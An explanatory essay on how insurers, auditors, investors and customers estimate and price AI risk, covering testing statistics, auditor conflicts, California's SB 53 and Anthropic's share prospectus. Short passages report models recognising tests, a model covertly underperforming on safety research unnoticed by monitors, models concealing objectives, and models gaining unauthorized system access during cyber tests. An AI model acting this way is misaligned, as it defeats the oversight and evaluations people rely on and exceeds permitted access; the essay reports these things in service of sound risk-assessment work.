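# Outside Parties with Money at Stake in Accurate Estimates of AI Risk

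## Background: when money rewards an accurate estimate

AI developers usually publish some account of how safe each new model is, including what it can do, how often it fails, and how well its safeguards hold up. Most readers cannot repeat the tests, and the developer earns more when the results are reassuring. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complained that such claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors whom companies select. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have also tested some models, so "entirely" is a slight overstatement, but the complaint applies to most of what the public can read.

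Some outside parties estimate the same risks themselves and lose money if they are wrong. Liability insurers, the most familiar example, collect a premium and in return pay the damages a customer owes for harming someone else, up to a policy limit. An insurer that underestimates an AI system's risk pays out more in claims than it collected, while one that overestimates it loses customers by charging too much. Warranty providers cover a narrower risk. They sell performance warranties, which pay if an AI system misses a measured target agreed in advance, such as an error rate, and they also lose money on payouts if they underestimate the risk and lose sales if they overestimate it. Reinsurers insure the insurers. Their worst losses come when many policies have to pay at once, but if they overestimate that danger, they turn away premiums that a competitor will accept.

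The other two kinds of outsider are business customers, who buy and use AI systems, and short sellers. A bank that trusts a chatbot too much pays for the chatbot's mistakes in refunds and lawsuits, but if it trusts the chatbot too little, it misses out on a useful tool that its competitors have. Short sellers borrow a company's shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit when other investors have been too optimistic about the company. A short seller who exaggerates the danger loses money as the price rises, while one who underestimates it only misses a profit.

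### Why an insurer pays for errors both ways

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that an insurer loses money on claims if it sets its price too low and loses the client if it sets it too high.

If a policy has a limit of $10 million and each year carries a 2% chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit, with no other losses, claims average 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000 a year. A real premium would also cover salaries, the cost of capital and some profit. An insurer that believes the chance is 1% charges $100,000 and wins the business, but on average it pays out twice what it takes in. Its loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned) is 200%. An insurer that believes the chance is 4% asks for $400,000 and loses the customer to a rival quoting $220,000.

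The penalty for underestimating risk can take years to arrive. With a single policy, the insurer charging $100,000 has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times), and its price will seem adequate until a claim comes. An insurer with many policies is likely to discover the mistake much sooner. With 1,000 such policies, it collects $100 million a year and should expect about 20 losses, costing $200 million. Its chance of at least breaking even in the first year, with ten losses or fewer, is only about one in a hundred. That calculation assumes that the losses are independent. Correlated losses, which tend to happen together because they share a cause, can give even a large insurer many years with few claims and then a ruinous one.

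An insurer that overestimates a risk loses business only if a rival is ready to quote less, so a lone insurer in a new market can overcharge for years. A high price also doesn't always mean a high estimate. Weil expects insurers to charge extra where the evidence is thin, so a $400,000 premium could reflect an estimated risk of 4%, or an estimate of 2% plus a large surcharge for uncertainty.

An insurer also has to distinguish high-risk customers from low-risk ones. Suppose half its customers have a 1% risk of a $10 million loss, half have a 3% risk, and it charges everyone $200,000. That price is right on average, but a better-informed rival can offer the safer half $120,000, leaving the first insurer with the customers who cost it an average of $300,000 each. This is called adverse selection, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists it among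 the reasons insurers study a client's habits before taking it on. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has a financial interest in the subject. But in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) acknowledges that critics have found insurers deliberately underpricing risk to gain market share.

Insurance also changes the risk the insurer is trying to estimate. Trout defines moral hazard as the drop in a customer's incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss, and it grows with the policy limit. Suppose the developer in the example could cut its risk from 2% to 1% by spending $50,000 a year on better monitoring. Without insurance, the spending would be worthwhile because it would reduce the developer's losses by an average of $100,000 a year. With full insurance at a fixed premium of $200,000, the developer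 would spend the $50,000 but the savings would go to the insurer. An insurer that can see the monitoring can restore the incentive by cutting the premium to $100,000. Insurers can also make the customer pay the first part of any loss, require certain precautions as a condition of cover, carry out inspections, or refuse claims from customers who broke the terms.

Scholars have argued for decades about how often these tools outweigh the moral hazard. Trout argues that it depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Either way, an insurer has to keep its estimate up to date, because its money is at risk for as long as the policy runs.

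### Checkers who work for the company they check

Suppose the developer hires an assessment firm for $50,000 a year to estimate the same 2% risk, and the firm will not pay for any loss. If the firm reports 1%, it keeps its fee and probably gets another next year. If it reports 4%, the developer may look for a different firm, much as a customer may leave an insurer that quotes too high. But a firm that correctly reports 2% can also lose the contract to a rival willing to report 1%. Because the rival won't pay for the loss either, it has no sum at stake to deter it from underestimating the risk, and firms can lose business for high estimates whether or not they are wrong.

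Credit-rating agencies are the standard example. They grade bonds and similar securities by how safe they are, with AAA as the top grade. Investors once paid for these ratings by subscription, but in 1970 the agencies began charging the issuer, the party selling the security, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a US Senate investigation into the 2008 crash. Under this arrangement, the three largest agencies increased their combined annual revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex securities, according to evidence from the investigation that Senator Carl Levin presented for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in April 2010.

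Many of those securities were bundles of home loans. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* documents that analysts at Moody's and Standard & Poor's knew the mortgage market was getting riskier, but accurate ratings might have put off buyers, slowed the production of new bundles and cut the agencies' own profits. The majority of a separate official inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", a phrase Rusch quotes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. Four commissioners dissented from the report. Issuers still typically pay for ratings, as the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* explains.

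Changing who pays does not necessarily solve the problem. Investors paid for ratings before the crash of 1929, and the agencies still did poorly at anticipating the fall in bond prices. The difference was that investors then lost interest in buying ratings, and the business stagnated for decades.

Weil thinks AI policy is about to repeat the later mistake. Under a popular set of proposals, the government licenses private firms, or "independent verification organizations", to certify that developers handle serious risks properly, and each developer typically chooses and pays its own verifier. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, to retain one. The threshold is more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its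 sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. OpenAI has endorsed it, according to CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Weil expects competition among verifiers to weaken the checking, because developers will shop around for the most lenient one. Supporters expect competition to improve it.

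Voluntary arrangements have a similar gap. A White House accord of September 29, 2026 calls on AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so she gains if the rules favor established auditors.

Supporters of private verifiers reply that a verifier which passes a dangerous model will lose first its reputation and then its licence. Fathom, a nonprofit that has championed the idea, stresses the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Under the House bill, regulators would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had passed turned out not to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had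 reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed to carry out. The bill also forbids making the fee depend on the result of a separate yearly audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

These penalties give a verifier some reason to be rigorous, as Weil grants, because one with several large clients has a lot to lose from a single scandal. But he objects that they only work if officials can recognize a lenient verifier, and an agency with the expertise to do that reliably would have less need to outsource the checking. The bill also puts little of the verifier's own money behind its judgment. After a disaster, a licensed verifier could lose its business but would very rarely owe damages, because it would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses from models it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death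 or serious injury.

The Federation of American Scientists would curb developers' shopping for lenient auditors by having a neutral federal clearinghouse assign the auditors. This would remove much of the reward for leniency but would not add a financial penalty for being wrong. Weil would add one by requiring developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurer do the verifying.

### Underwriters Laboratories

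Both sides of this argument cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American testing organization whose mark appears on billions of products, in support of their view. It began with fire insurers. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* traces it to the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where fires kept breaking out in a hall lit by 100,000 electric bulbs. The city's fire insurance authorities turned to William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector. By 1894 he was running a laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station, with $350 worth of equipment and money from two insurers' associations. His first test checked a manufacturer's claim that its asbestos paper neither absorbed water nor burned. He found that it did absorb water but would not burn.

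Those insurers would have to pay for the fires if Merrill approved unsafe wiring. But around 1916, fees from manufacturers grew large enough to cover the laboratory's costs, and the insurance industry ended its direct support. UL now had, in principle, the same conflict of interest that rating agencies would have after 1970, but it kept refusing products. Electric irons, for example, came on the market in 1912, sold well and often started fires, and according to Wernick, UL did not list one until 1926.

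Weil's explanation is that the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a safety mark they can trust, and manufacturers therefore want one too. UL's methods must also have helped. In a 1914 address, which Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, Merrill insisted that testing a single sample was not enough. His inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, as often as daily, and only goods that matched the approved sample got labels. For some industries, the laboratory retested goods after months or years of use. Merrill was promoting his own organization, but the system he described made it hard for a manufacturer to pass the test with one good specimen and then sell something worse.

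Another reason, which may matter as much as Weil's, is that insurers kept using the laboratory's results after they stopped funding it. In the early 1920s, for instance, an aircraft owner needed a UL airworthiness certificate to get insurance. The manufacturer paid for the test, but the insurer, which had money at stake, decided how much to rely on the result.

The comparison with AI is weakest where the harm falls on strangers. Weil gives the example of an AI model that attacks a company's computers without hurting the model's developer or customer. In that case, the customer has little reason to demand a strict test, and an insurer has a reason only if it covers the damage.

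### Four questions

These cases suggest four things to ask about any outsider with money at stake.

1. Does the party lose from errors in both directions? An insurer with competitors does, up to a point. Weil concedes that for tail risks, small chances of an extremely large loss, it may have no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it could never pay the bill.
2. Can it see the evidence? Having money at stake is a reason to look, and no guarantee of finding anything. Even assessors with good access struggle to build tests that measure what they want to measure, as the Center for Democracy and Technology notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).
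3. Can it act on what it finds? An insurer can raise the premium or demand a repair before it renews a policy. A small business customer may have no choice beyond buying or not buying.
4. Does anyone else learn the result? A premium is normally a term in a private contract. Verifiers would do better on this point, because the House bill would make developers publish their reports, with redactions, within 30 days. Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments too.

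A party can also protect its money by declining to take part. An insurer can refuse cover, a customer can decide not to buy, and a short seller can pick another company. Several large insurers were preparing to refuse cover for some AI losses when Riedenstein (2025) wrote *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Declining may well be prudent, but it produces no estimate. In the example above, an insurer that put the yearly chance of a loss at 30% and one that had no idea of the chance could both refuse to quote, and outsiders could not tell them apart.

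## What an outsider can check in a developer's safety claims

Some of the safety claims that developers publish are much easier to check than others. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. Anyone with an account can test that. If the developer also claims that the underlying model could not help a novice make nerve gas even with the safeguards switched off, only someone whom the developer gives that version can test it. If it claims that its staff review every alarm from its monitoring system within an hour, an outsider would need logs, documents and interviews to check.

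### Testing the public product

A tester has black-box access to a model when they can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see how it works inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system and lets the auditor try new questions. Insurers, customers and short sellers can get it for the price of a subscription.

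One failure is enough to refute a claim that a chatbot never does something. Checking a claim about how often it fails takes more work, and the lower the claimed rate, the more tests are needed. Suppose the tests are independent and representative of real use, and each has the same chance p of showing a failure. The chance that n tests show no failures is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. If the failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

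After 300 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

Smaller tests provide very little evidence about failures this rare. If a developer claims a failure rate of one in a million and the true rate is ten in a million, 10,000 tests will still find no failures about 90% of the time, compared with 99% if the claim is true. An insurer that ran them could barely tell the two cases apart, but on a product that handles a billion conversations a day, the higher rate would mean 10,000 failures a day instead of 1,000.

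Three million tests would cost $30,000 at one cent per short question, but $30 million at $10 per long job by an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. Someone also has to recognize the failures. If the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Real testing rarely meets the assumptions behind the bound. Testers often generate prompts by varying a template. If three million prompts come from 3,000 templates, and all the prompts from one template succeed or fail together, the tester has in effect run only 3,000 tests, and the bound is one in a thousand. The bound also applies only to the version tested. When the developer changes the model or the filters around it, the outsider must either test again or assume, without testing, that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

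Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for inputs that make a safeguard fail. If it fails on one random attempt in a million, someone who automates three million attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. They can then reuse and share the prompt that worked, and the safeguard may fail almost every time someone uses it. Tests on ordinary prompts can't set an upper limit on the failure rate under attack, even if the safeguard passes all of them.

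Tests can also leave out part of real use. Suppose they miss a kind of conversation that makes up 1% of traffic and goes wrong once in a thousand times. The overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the bound from three million clean tests. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* now looks too strong in describing black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". In a draft of its share prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026, Anthropic called its models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). More tests of the same kind would not help, since the model could detect those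 too.

### Access that only the developer can give

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations. With this access, an auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to defeat the safeguards instead of guessing, study how the model arrives at an answer, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further).

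Fine-tuning matters for the nerve gas example because a model that refuses 10,000 requests may still be able to help with them. If it is able and has only been trained to refuse, a thief who copied the weights could train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below, so they can be more confident in their conclusions. Even at the lowest level, where an audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months, auditors have more access than the public. They can use several versions of the model, switch off the classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs),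 and read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

They also see the model's logits, the scores used to pick each next word. An auditor can use these to compute the probability of a particular forbidden answer, and so can detect a one-in-a-million chance without running the three million tests. This only works for wordings the auditor thought to check, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

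For claims about the company itself, the proposal lists safety documentation, records of governance decisions, information on past incidents, and interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product.

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly got the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. The third reason is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognize when it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, was positioning itself to do embedded work, so it has an interest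 in the argument. But the point about internal use is hard to dispute, because a test of the finished product cannot catch something that went wrong months earlier on the developer's own servers.

Developers gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic also works with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that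 the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. This removes one reason to flatter the company, but it also means the people with the best access to the evidence have no investment to lose if they get the risk wrong.

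Parties with money at stake mostly have to rely on what these evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A reader therefore gets METR's judgment and a rough idea of what is missing, which is much more than a bare assurance, but cannot use the evidence to calculate a price. An insurer that audits a customer before selling it cover may be able to ask for more evidence.

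### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can check some safety claims against published documents, without special access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The frameworks must describe how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

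In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, compared the framework with the release and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

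OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it had explained that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

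Critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the lack of autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

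The Midas Project did not need access to the model to spot an apparent mismatch between OpenAI's safety framework and its release of the model. But OpenAI's defense depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and outsiders could judge that only from the company's proxy tests and its experts' opinion. The mismatch was visible only because the framework was specific, and outsiders have less to check when a developer promises less. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, noted that SB 53 demands little of a company, which adopts a safety plan of its own choice, may change it, and must not violate it or lie about it.

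### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company must describe the risks to investors before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its description with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, 2026, and later set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so the filing does not show that the SEC has checked the safety claims in it.

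The central warning in Anthropic's SEC filing is that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and users lack appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them. It also acknowledges that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

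Some of the disclosures describe past events. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

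Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A week after its first filing, Anthropic amended it to say that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold in its own safety framework for AI dramatically speeding up progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

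Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's risk factors are. Mills called them the wildest in the history of share offerings, and they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the text closely and concluded that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both views can be right, because most of the section covers other subjects, such as computing contracts and a dispute with the Pentagon.

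The prospectus's warning about existential risk gives no probability, which is the larger difficulty for someone trying to price the risk. An insurer offering $10 million of cover would need at least $100,000 a year if it put the chance of a full loss at 1%, and $1,000 if it put the chance at 0.01%, but the warning would be worded the same in either case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that is a personal judgment that isn't based on a series of tests or past losses.

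Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that the list includes job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes as possible costs to Anthropic but leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He has a stake in this criticism, since he runs a rival register of AI harms that he would like companies to answer to. Still, a liability insurer would need the missing figure, because it pays for damage to other people.

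### What liability for misstatement adds

Talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and even helped its brand, according to The State of AI, a news site, but investors can sue over what a prospectus says. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company can owe damages for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if the mistake was innocent. Investors who sue over other public statements usually have to show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

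*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a company's public safety claims. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in California and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to report to regulators what had actually happened. The full account came out after the state suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court compared the public statements with the regulatory record and let key claims proceed. The ruling did not decide whether those claims were true.

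New laws will create more such records for AI developers. SB 53 requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens that to 72 hours. It also requires regular confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, which must not be materially false or misleading. Insurers and short sellers won't normally see these documents, but a developer that publishes a more optimistic account risks having them come out in a lawsuit. Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from about seven in 2023.

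Liability also has the side effect of making safety claims less useful. The court in the Cruise case let investors challenge the company's statement that its cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defines that term. It did not let them challenge the statement that the cars were "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, therefore advise companies that plain, nontechnical language is legally safer, since a court is less likely to measure it against a definition. Courts often dismiss general statements about safety as puffery, which is sales talk too vague to be false. A developer following this advice would avoid publishing a failure rate, which is the figure an insurer most needs.

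A company may face a lawsuit if its prospectus leaves out a serious risk, but it loses almost nothing by adding an unlikely one to a list of hundreds. The people drafting the prospectus therefore have little reason to leave out remote risks or to rank them, whereas an insurer that overstates risks can lose customers to cheaper rivals.

### What the developer does not know

All of this assumes that the developer knows the truth and might shade it, but sometimes the developer doesn't know. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure how well their aims match its intentions "may decline as a result". In the September draft, it also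 warned that it may not discover some abilities until a model is in use and has caused a serious incident.

Ordinary mistakes inside a company can stay hidden too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use disabled the blocking of dangerous biological content in conversations with Anthropic's contractors. The setting also turned off logging, so the conversations never reached anyone whose job was to review them. Anthropic later used one of its models to check every message people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. A customer testing the public chatbot could not have noticed the problem, and an auditor who asked for the review logs would not have found these conversations in them. Anthropic wrote that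 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors before April 2026.

A developer that sincerely reported that its filters were working during that period would have been wrong, and the threat of a lawsuit could at most have given it a reason to check more carefully. Checking more carefully doesn't always settle the question. METR's team saw the evidence that Anthropic later redacted from the November assessment, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

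## Liability insurers: how they assess, price and exclude AI

An insurer can refuse to sell a policy until the applicant answers its questions, which gives it more leverage than a member of the public testing a chatbot. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers could use that leverage when covering AI agents, from the application form to the payment of a claim. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, and his co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the document is a proposal, and insurers today often do less than it describes.

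Suppose a start-up sells banks an AI agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds, and it applies for $10 million of liability cover.

### From questionnaire to test results

The underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, starts with a questionnaire. It covers the start-up's revenue and sector, whether the agent deals with the public, whether it acts or only recommends actions, and how much of its work people review. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful questions are about staff, such as who manages AI risk, what powers they have and whether they can explain basic precautions. One such precaution is the "rule of two", which allows an agent to do at most two of three risky things: process untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can see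 account balances must have no way to send messages out, so that a malicious email can't make it leak the balances.

At this step the insurer relies on the applicant's word, and applicants often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Many insurers don't ask at all. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey which found that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI, and that most of the survey answers reflected opinion. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different firms, and underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants, but Trout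 and colleagues doubt that these differences explain the whole gap.

The next step is an audit against a standard such as AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025 and revises every quarter. Standards differ most clearly in how they treat hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention them. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework lists them as a risk and recommends safeguards. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether an agent's answers match its source documents, and the agent must pass third-party tests to be certified. Of the four standards that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 sets minimum test scores. AIUC employees were comparing their own product with its rivals, but they disclosed this and acknowledged that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and always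 changing.

The audit gives the insurer evidence from someone other than the applicant. How far the insurer can trust it depends partly on who chose the auditor, for the same reason as with verifiers. AIUC has a reason to keep its standard strict, because lax screening would lead to more claims, but it also has a reason to keep the standard passable, because it can't sell cover to firms that fail.

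*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that managing general agents, including AIUC, dominate the market for specialist AI cover. A managing general agent chooses customers and sets their premiums on behalf of insurers, which pay most or all of the claims, and it usually earns a commission. The people who assess an AI system may therefore work for a firm that loses little when a claim comes in. The insurers can protect themselves by tying the commission to profits or by withdrawing their backing.

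The audit mostly covers the start-up's own work, such as its filters, the permissions it gives the agent and its plan for incidents. AIUC-1 has no controls for the company that supplies the underlying model.

Insurers can gather the most evidence of their own at the testing stage. Performance evaluations measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to find out how badly it can fail, ideally over long conversations, because agents often refuse less firmly by the tenth prompt than on the first. In systems with several agents, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others stop the error or spread it.

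An insurer that commissions these tests has its own evidence. A summary of tests the start-up ran itself is better evidence than a questionnaire, but the insurer can't tell which results the start-up left out. In both cases, testers can examine only what the start-up lets them see, so Trout and colleagues suggest lower premiums for applicants who grant deeper access.

Competition discourages insurers from requiring audits, because applicants dislike them. Testudo, another specialist in AI cover, advertised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Instead, Testudo tracked AI lawsuits and offered brokers reports on their clients' exposure. Avoiding audits may win customers quickly, but some of them may be firms that expected to fail an audit.

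### A price without a loss history

Insurers usually base their prices on past claims. They have few claims for AI agents, and these go out of date quickly because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. An AIUC analysis of 2023 to 2025 found that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5 times a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also see signs that the worst incidents are getting more expensive.

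They propose the following formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three factors adjust the price for the system's design, for the industry where it is used, and for accumulation, meaning correlated losses across many customers.

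As a made-up example, suppose the start-up's agent makes a costly mistake in 5 of 10,000 realistic test conversations and will hold 2 million conversations this year. At the same rate, it will make 1,000 costly mistakes. If each costs the insurer $200 on average, the expected loss is $200,000. The underwriter multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 because errors in banking are expensive, and by 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $300,000. To keep 20% of the premium as profit, the insurer charges $300,000 ÷ 0.8, or $375,000.

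Each step adds uncertainty. Five failures in 10,000 tests give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.016% to 0.117% for the true failure rate. That range alone could put the premium between about $120,000 and $875,000. More tests would narrow the range but would not show how many mistakes turn into claims, since many customers never notice an error or never complain.

Severity is even harder to estimate. An insurer can use figures from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, on the assumption that defamation by a chatbot should cost about as much as defamation by an employee. CSIS argues that AI losses have no stable average, because they have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That range overstates the problem for the start-up's insurer, because the settlement concerned how a developer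 got its training material, and a bank's refund agent can't cause that kind of loss. Losses from a single kind of use should vary much less, though nobody has enough claims yet to show how much less.

Red teaming is meant to reveal the largest losses an AI agent could cause. If testers can make the agent disclose one customer's balance but can't make it move money, the insurer has some reason to expect smaller losses. But a later attacker may succeed where the testers failed, so this is weaker evidence than Trout and colleagues imply when they write that such a system has a "meaningfully truncated" tail risk.

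The discount for safeguards may also count some of them twice. If the testers left the agent's filters on, the filters have already lowered the measured failure rate, and multiplying by 0.8 gives the start-up credit for them again. The factor makes more sense for precautions that the tests could not measure, such as the ability to shut the agent down quickly.

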